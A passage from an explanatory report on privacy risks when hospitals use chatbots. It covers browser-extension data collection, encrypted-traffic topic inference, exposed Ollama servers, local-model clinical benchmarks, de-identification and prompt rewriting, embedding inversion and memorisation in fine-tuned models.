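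Memory can also keep a temporary complaint on record as a lasting description of the user. One entry that Zaman and Hoque reproduce, with identifying details changed, records that the user has a persistent dry cough and a low evening fever. If the user recovers and never mentions it again, the entry may stay unchanged. The user may not know the entry exists, since in the researchers' own tests ChatGPT did not always display a notice when it saved something. Neither study covers the newer memories that ChatGPT compiles in the background.

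### What browser assistants send

In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) tested ten popular Chrome extensions that let a chatbot read and summarise the page a user is on. They routed a laptop's traffic through a program that decrypted and recorded it, then visited 20 websites with each extension. Half of the sites held private information, and the researchers logged in to these with their own accounts. On each site, they asked the chatbot to summarise the page and then answer a question about it.

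None of the ten extensions ran its model in the browser. Nine sent the request to the extension company's server, and the tenth sent it straight to ChatGPT. When the researchers opened the record of a medical visit on a university health portal, several assistants sent its contents to their companies' servers. Some could then answer questions about the patient's medical history. One extension, Merlin, also collected what users typed into forms, including a social security number on a US tax website. Merlin sent users' questions to Google Analytics, a service that measures website traffic.

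A user who asks for a summary should expect the assistant to read the page, and the researchers found no extension that monitored ordinary scrolling and clicking in the background. However, a summary does not require collecting form entries or sending copies to an analytics company. Other extensions were more careful. Perplexity's extension sent only the page's address to its server, which then tried to fetch the page, a method that cannot work for pages behind a login. Wiseone asked for consent on each new website.

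The audit found that two extensions collected data their companies had told users they did not collect. Harpa promised on its Chrome store page that "we do not collect or sell userdata", yet its extension collected whole pages, including health records and private messages. The extension's formal disclosures did list website content, which contradicted that promise. Perplexity had declared that its extension collected no data, but the extension sent the company page addresses and users' questions.

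HIPAA binds neither a patient who reads their own record with their own extension nor the extension company, so the collection of health records in that case is not the clear HIPAA violation that Vekaria and colleagues call it. But if the Ohio doctor had such an extension running while using the hospital's records system, asking it to summarise a chart would disclose PHI to a company with no business associate agreement, however carefully the hospital had configured its approved chatbot. A hospital should therefore control which extensions staff can install.

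The researchers tested one website per category, and their results for individual products may be out of date because they used extension versions from around early 2025. Their method tracks data only as far as the company's server, so it can disprove a promise not to collect data but not a promise to delete it afterwards.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

Encryption hides the words of a chat in transit, but not the size and timing of the data packets. Many chatbots send a reply piece by piece as the model produces it, so the packets form a pattern that depends partly on the text. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) asked whether somebody watching a network could use that pattern to work out the topic of a chat. The observer could be an internet provider, a government or another person on the same Wi-Fi.

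Researchers tested 28 hosted models with 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained programs to pick out the money laundering questions from the encrypted replies alone. For 17 of the models, the best program scored above 98% on a scale where 100% means perfect separation.

The researchers also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the topic. For 17 models, they projected that a program could catch up to 20% of the target conversations without a single false alarm. This projection is less certain than it sounds. For four of these models, the share of correct alarms falls from 100% to 10.5% when the program has to catch half of the targets. That is the drop one would expect from a single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated test questions:

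0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 10,000/2,343) ≈ 10.5%.

A test of that size cannot reliably measure an error rate of one in 10,000, and the researchers advise interpreting the result conservatively. They also tested only one topic and only single questions. An observer might learn more from long conversations, or less from the mixed traffic of a real network. According to iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*, there was no indication that anyone had used the method outside the laboratory.

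The researchers began warning providers in June 2025. According to Microsoft's blog post on the study, *Whisper Leak* (2025), OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had introduced protections by November. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece of the reply to disguise its length, and Mistral does something similar. In a test on one model that Microsoft hosts, the added text lowered the program's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk. That may be right, because a small loss of accuracy produces many false alarms when the topic is rare, but Microsoft was assessing its own fix.

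The encryption itself worked, so these findings are consistent with a promise to encrypt chats in transit. Such a promise covers the content of a chat but not necessarily its subject. A hospital can reduce the risk further by having its software fetch each reply in one piece. When the model runs on the device, its replies don't cross the network and can't be observed there, although a web search by the assistant still creates traffic.

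### Local models that strangers can reach

*PrivacySIM* (2026) describes an international survey of 422 people by Zufferey and colleagues, in which users of local models reported sharing most kinds of personal data more often than other chatbot users did. The answers were self-reported and cannot show why the groups differed. Local users may have trusted the model more, or chosen it because they already had sensitive material to discuss. In either case, a mistake in setting up a local model could expose more personal data than a similar mistake with a hosted service.

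Ollama, a popular program for running local models, by default accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on. Changing one setting opens it to other machines, and without a firewall or login, that can include any machine on the internet. Over 293 days, the security company SentinelOne and the internet scanning company Censys found 175,108 Ollama servers reachable from the internet in 130 countries, according to SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*.

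Other counts are much lower. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found Ollama on about 21,100 machines in a single day, and Censys was highly confident that 10,600 instances were exposed. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* searched a commercial index of internet-connected devices and reported just over 1,100 exposed Ollama servers in September 2025. The one-day count is the better guide to how many servers are open at any time, because the 175,108 is a running total and 36% of those servers turned up only once. Home internet connections can also change address, so the total may count some machines more than once.

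The scans do not show what share of local models is exposed, because nobody knows how many people run one privately. Also, not all the servers are local in the usual sense. By one of SentinelOne's classifications, 32% were in the data centres of large cloud companies, and another 32% were on home and telecom networks.

The chat app usually keeps the conversation history, so a stranger who connects to an open Ollama server can use the model but will not necessarily find earlier chats. The danger is greater if the model can search files or operate other software. Almost half of the servers in the SentinelOne scan advertised that they could call outside tools. Some also appeared to be set up to search documents, and a stranger might get such a server to summarise a confidential file just by asking. The scan recorded what the servers could do and did not establish whether anyone had taken patients'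 data from them.

Software flaws can expose conversations too. In May 2026, the security firm Cyera disclosed a flaw that let outsiders read parts of an Ollama server's working memory, including users' conversations (NewMaxx, 2026, *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*). A corrected version had been available since February, but each server remained vulnerable until its owner installed it.

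Ollama's default setting keeps the model private, but these findings show that its owner can still expose it. The risk is highest when a hospital moves from separate laptops to one shared server, because the server has to accept connections from other machines. The hospital should limit connections to its own network, require a login and check that the server cannot be reached from outside.

### A server and an app are different cases

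A scan finds only machines that answer requests from the internet. A model running inside a phone app normally does not answer such requests, so these figures do not describe those apps. Cisco's list of software to search for includes LM Studio and GPT4All, desktop programs that people mostly use as chat apps but that can also serve a model to other programs. Whether these programs can be reached from the internet depends on their settings and the network around them.

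For an ordinary app, what it sends out matters more, and a scan cannot show that. A hospital could adapt the method Vekaria and colleagues used on browser extensions. Its technicians would enter details of an invented patient with a very unusual name into the app, record the outgoing traffic and search it for that name. A quicker test is to disconnect the device from the internet. If the app still writes the letter, the model is on the device. But the app may save usage data and send them once the connection returns, so the technicians should keep recording for a while after reconnecting.

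## Experiments on local models and on protecting what is sent

A hospital can keep its discharge letters off other companies' servers only if a model on its own machines writes them well enough. Researchers test this by giving local and hosted models the same tasks and scoring their answers. This is a fairer comparison than everyday use allows, but the results depend on who scores the answers and go out of date within months.

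### Everyday questions

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) ran more than 20 local models on about a million single questions. Half were real chatbot prompts from WildChat. Most of the others were reasoning problems in subjects such as physics, and the rest came from two multiple-choice exams. An answer to a WildChat prompt counted as a success if a language model judged it at least as good as the answer from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model.

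The headline figure of 88.7% is the share of questions that at least one of the local models handled. No user would get that rate, because nobody knows beforehand which model will succeed on a given question. One of the exams offers ten options per question, so if 20 models picked their answers at random, at least one would be right about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰).

The fairer figure is the 71.3% achieved by the best single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The best local model of 2023 reached 23.2%. Local models did much better on the chat prompts, where the best one succeeded 89% of the time, than on the reasoning problems (65%). Drafting a letter from notes is probably closer to the chat prompts.

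But "local" here means a desktop Mac with 128 GB of memory. Qwen3-14B, which would fit on a good laptop, averaged 60%, and Qwen3-4B about 50%. Shrinking a model from 16 bits per weight to 4 lowered its score by roughly another five percentage points.

In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

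### Speed

A phone can now run a useful model, but slowly. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an offline medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. *Millie 2* (2026) describes running a 177-billion-parameter model on an iPhone with 12 GB of working memory by loading parts of the model as the phone needs them.

| Device | Model | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | Qwen3-4B at 4 bits | 37 seconds per question |
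| Mac with an M4 Max chip | Qwen3-4B at 4 bits | 3.5 seconds per question |
| Flagship mobile device, main processor | Gemma 4 E4B | 43 seconds per answer |
| The same device, graphics processor | Gemma 4 E4B | 19 seconds per answer |
| iPhone 18 Pro | 177-billion-parameter model, compressed | 14 tokens per second at first, 9 over a long reply |

At 14 tokens per second, the iPhone 18 Pro would write a 300-token draft in about 21 seconds, not counting the time it needs to read the conversation history. A doctor could accept that wait for one draft of a letter, but perhaps not for ten.

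### Clinical tasks

Munim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support*, gave local and hosted models 207 radiology cases, each with the patient's history, the scan findings and a list of possible diagnoses. Google's Gemma 4 31B, a local model, chose correctly in 86.5% of the cases, compared with 89.4% for GPT-5.1 and 91.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both hosted. The difference between Gemma and GPT-5.1 is six cases, which could easily be chance. But Gemma 4 31B takes up about 16 GB even at 4 bits per weight, and the smallest model tested, Qwen3.5 9B, chose correctly in only 76.3% of the cases.

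Of the models' wrong answers, 87.2% were still plausible diagnoses for the case. Such mistakes are worse than nonsense in one respect, because a tired doctor is more likely to accept them.

Several other studies tested whether models can extract facts from reports. They score a model on recall, the share of the real findings that it reports, and precision, the share of its reported findings that are real. A measure called F1 combines the two:

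F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had models read 100 reports on head scans and classify any bleeding in the skull by how recent it was. Gemma 3 12B scored 0.667 as downloaded and 0.845 after fine-tuning on 2,000 other reports. GPT-4o scored 0.850. The researchers estimate that the fine-tuning would fit on a 24 GB consumer graphics card.

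This tie is with a hosted model from 2024, not a current one. The method also relied on a hosted model, GPT-4o, to label the training reports. A hospital that copied it would have to send out 2,000 reports, with identifiers removed, before it could process later ones locally. On fresh bleeds, every model's errors were false alarms rather than missed cases. False alarms are the safer error when a system flags scans for a second look, but a discharge letter that reports a bleed the patient never had could lead a family doctor to stop a medicine the patient needs.

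Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health tested 46 models on identifying which of 29 conditions appeared in 380 clinical notes (*Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, 2026). Llama 3.3 70B scored 72.5% and GPT-4o 70.7%. The researchers ran Llama on a computing cluster, so this result applies to a hospital's own server rather than a laptop. Small models of the same family did far worse. Llama 3.2 1B reported so many conditions that weren't in the notes that only a fifth of its findings were right.

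The study appeared in November 2026, but its models are much older, and newer local models perform much better. In *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models*, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.88 on 500 notes and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.73, even though the researchers had developed their instructions mostly with Llama.

Extraction is easiest when reports follow a template. *Who labels best?* compared local and hosted models on scan reports about blood clots in the lungs, and the best of each scored 0.98. The local models took a median of 8.1 hours to process the whole set, and the hosted models took 5.2. When a simple rule-based program went first and passed on only the reports it couldn't handle, the work took one hour.

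None of these tasks involves writing summaries, which the doctors in Munich and Ohio want. The closest evidence comes from *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark in which ten models, including the local model Gemma 3, summarised the records of invented patients. The models rarely made up findings, but they did leave things out, and most of their errors were of this kind. A doctor checking a draft therefore has to compare it with the record, because reading the draft alone won't reveal a missing allergy.

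A hospital still has to test a model on its own letters, especially if they are in German, because most of this research uses English text. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* tests six models on French notes from a Swiss hospital and proposes a procedure that other hospitals can repeat. Such a test would also give the Munich hospital evidence on whether sending diagnoses to an outside provider is necessary in GDPR's sense, a question that no published benchmark can settle.

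The test has to be fairly large. If the hospital checked 100 letters and found no wrong dose, the true error rate could still be 3%, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of writing 100 letters without a wrong dose.

### Removing identifiers before sending

If the local model isn't good enough, the hospital can use it to remove identifying details from the text before sending it to a better model. In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, Burkin (2026) tested a free tool that combines fixed rules, Gemma 4 26B and a small model trained on clinical notes. Everything ran on one PC with a 16 GB graphics card. The strictest version removes whatever any of the three flags.

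In a set of nursing notes with 889 identifiers, the cautious version missed 10, while the best of the other openly available models that Burkin tested missed 35. However, only about 54% of the passages that the cautious version removed contained an identifier, and the rest were ordinary text. Leaving out the small clinical model raised that share to 83%, but the tool then missed 3.5% of the identifiers instead of 1.1%.

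Discharge summaries contain many more identifiers, about 59 each in Burkin's sample. The cautious version of the tool found 95.3% of them, missing nearly three in an average summary. This result may be too pessimistic. The summaries came from a public collection that had blanks in place of identifiers, and Burkin had filled the blanks with invented identifiers. Almost all the misses were names in blanks where the surrounding text didn't make clear what had been removed. The tool found 99.96% of the other identifiers.

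Burkin also had Gemma check the identifiers it had flagged. Gemma discarded about a quarter of the real ones, so a second check by the same model is not a safeguard.

Gemma needed about 0.4 seconds for a short nursing note. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) reports that a local language model was much slower on an older graphics card, taking 3 hours and 10 minutes for 300 hospital notes. A compact model trained only to find identifiers did the same job in 18.4 seconds, or in just over five minutes without a graphics card. In *SHIELD*, Posada (2026) published another compact model, which was trained to imitate larger ones. Compact models are more practical for a filter that has to check every message in a chat.

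Even a high detection rate does not establish whether a letter still counts as protected health information (PHI). Under HIPAA's Safe Harbor method, a letter with one missed surname fails, even if the tool found the other 58. HIPAA's other method, expert determination, depends on whether the recipient could identify a patient, which Burkin's study did not measure.

### Rewriting the request

Blacking out names can also make a request hard to answer. Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *PAPILLON*, let a local model rewrite the request instead. Suppose the Munich doctor wants to tell Dr Weber in Schwabing that Anna Huber, a 58-year-old teacher, can restart her blood thinner on Monday:

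1. The local model reads the request and writes a new one without the private details, such as "Write a short letter telling a family doctor that a patient can restart a blood thinner."
2. The hosted model receives only the new request and drafts a letter.
3. The local model combines this draft with the doctor's original request, putting back the names and the day.

The researchers searched automatically for the best instructions for the first and third steps. They then tested the system on 237 WildChat prompts that contained private details, with Llama 3.1 8B as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the hosted one. A language model judged whether each answer was at least as good as the one ChatGPT had originally given the user.

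| What the hosted model received | Answers judged good enough | Private details sent |
|---|---|---|
| The original prompt | 88.2% | 100% |
| The prompt with private details blacked out | 77.2% | 0% |
| The rewritten prompt (PAPILLON) | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Nothing, because the local model answered alone | 81.5% | 0% |

Blacking out the details gave worse answers than using the local model alone. Rewriting gave better ones, but the difference is only nine or ten prompts out of 237 and could be chance. The judge was also not very reliable, since human raters agreed with it only 65% to 71% of the time. The experiment shows that rewriting can hide most of the listed details without ruining the answer, but it is weaker evidence that sending the rewritten prompt to a server was worthwhile.

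The results depend heavily on the choice of local model. With Llama 3.2 1B, which would fit easily on a phone, 39.3% of the private details still reached the hosted model, and only 58% of the answers were good enough. Even the best version sometimes removed so much that the new request no longer matched what the user wanted. When asked to rewrite an email, it once sent the hosted model a question about cheap transport.

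The 7.5% figure is also too favourable for a hospital, because the researchers counted explicit details such as names and employers but not medical conditions, which are harder to list. The doctor's rewritten request still mentions the blood thinner. Such small clues would add up over ten turns, but the researchers tested only single requests.

Neither GDPR nor HIPAA sets a leakage rate below which a hospital needs no contract, so rewriting doesn't replace the Ohio hospital's business associate agreement (BAA). But it can help both hospitals show that they send only what the task needs.

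*Minions* (2025) divides the work differently and is meant for questions about long documents. The document stays on the device. The hosted model breaks the question into small tasks, the local model carries them out on sections of the document, and the hosted model combines the results. This cut the cost of the hosted model by a factor of 5 to 26. The method was designed to save money, and its privacy benefit depends on the question. If a doctor asks which of a patient's 40 old letters mentions a reaction to penicillin, the letters stay on the device, but the server still receives the information about the reaction.

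### Finding a patient without the name

Records may still identify a person after the names are removed. For *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data* (2013), the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney obtained a year of hospital records that contained no names but included details such as age, postcode and diagnoses. Sweeney then looked for newspaper stories about people who had gone to hospital that year. Of the 81 stories, 35 matched exactly one record.

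These were tables with full postcodes, which Safe Harbor would have removed, but someone could match a letter about a paragliding accident to a news story in the same way.

Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, asked language models to name the people in Swiss court rulings and Wikipedia articles after removing the names. The models identified many of the people from Wikipedia but few from the rulings, probably because their training data contained a great deal about famous people and almost nothing about ordinary litigants. Most patients are more like the litigants, so they should also be harder to identify. However, models have improved greatly since 2023, and one that searches the web might identify a patient who doesn't appear in its training data.

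A failed attempt to identify people proves less than a successful one, because researchers test only the means they thought of, while GDPR's test covers all means reasonably likely to be used. Sweeney's 35 matches show that those records were not anonymous. The models' failure to name the people in the court rulings shows only that those models could not do so from those texts.

### Recovering text from embeddings

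A hospital might hope to avoid the problem by storing or sending embeddings, the lists of numbers with which an app searches old chats, instead of the text. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that this offers little protection. Their method works like a guessing game:

1. One model looks at the embedding and guesses the text behind it.
2. The attacker computes the embedding of this guess and compares it with the real one.
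3. A second model uses the difference to correct the guess, and the attacker repeats the comparison until the guess stops improving.

In the best case, the method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Thirty-two tokens is about 24 words, enough for a name, a date of birth and a diagnosis. The method also recovered names from embeddings of clinical notes.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, repeated the attack on newer commercial embeddings. They used 800 short texts in each of five categories and allowed at most five rounds of correction. They recovered 47.4% of the health-related prompts and 24.5% of the general ones word for word (ignoring capitalization) from an OpenAI model's embeddings. The figures for the French company Mistral's model were 31.6% and 18.5%.

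The prompts were only 60 to 80 characters long, many may have started with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", and none came from a patient's record, so the result is not evidence that medical text is especially easy to recover. The fall from 92% also doesn't mean that newer embeddings are safer, because the two studies used different texts and settings.

The attacker needs the stored embeddings and access to the model that produced them, and anyone can buy access to a commercial model. Training the two attack models for OpenAI's embeddings took about 62 hours on five professional graphics cards, which a criminal group that had stolen a hospital's index could afford. The hospital should therefore protect embeddings as it protects the letters, and a provider that keeps only the embeddings still holds patient data.

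### What fine-tuned models repeat

Fine-tuning stores information in a less obvious place, the model's weights. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), Lukas, Salem and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on court cases, emails and health-related text. They then prompted the models to see which personal details they would reproduce. Their attacks extracted up to ten times as many personal details as earlier methods.

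They also tested differential privacy, a training method that adds random noise so that no single sentence can influence the weights much. It reduced the leakage, but the models still revealed about 3% of the personal details.

An earlier experiment on hospital notes was more reassuring. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained a model on notes into which they had inserted invented patient names. Simple probing did not usefully reveal which patient had which condition, though the researchers warned that better attacks might succeed. BERT also fills gaps in sentences rather than writing text, so the result is weak evidence about a chatbot trained on discharge letters.

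The Hamburg Commissioner recommends training on invented letters as a precaution, but Mansuri and colleagues' results suggest that this can hurt performance. When they trained Gemma on 2,000 reports made up by GPT-4o, it scored 0.645, slightly below its score before any training. Training on real reports with the identifiers removed worked far better, but that approach relies on the hospital having found every identifier.

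A hospital that trains a model on real letters can check for memorisation. Before training, it adds letters about a few invented patients with unusual names. Afterwards, it gives the model the start of each invented letter and checks whether the model supplies the diagnosis. If it does, real patients' diagnoses are probably in the weights too. If it does not, the hospital has ruled out only the prompts it tried, and someone who steals a laptop with the weights on it can keep trying others.
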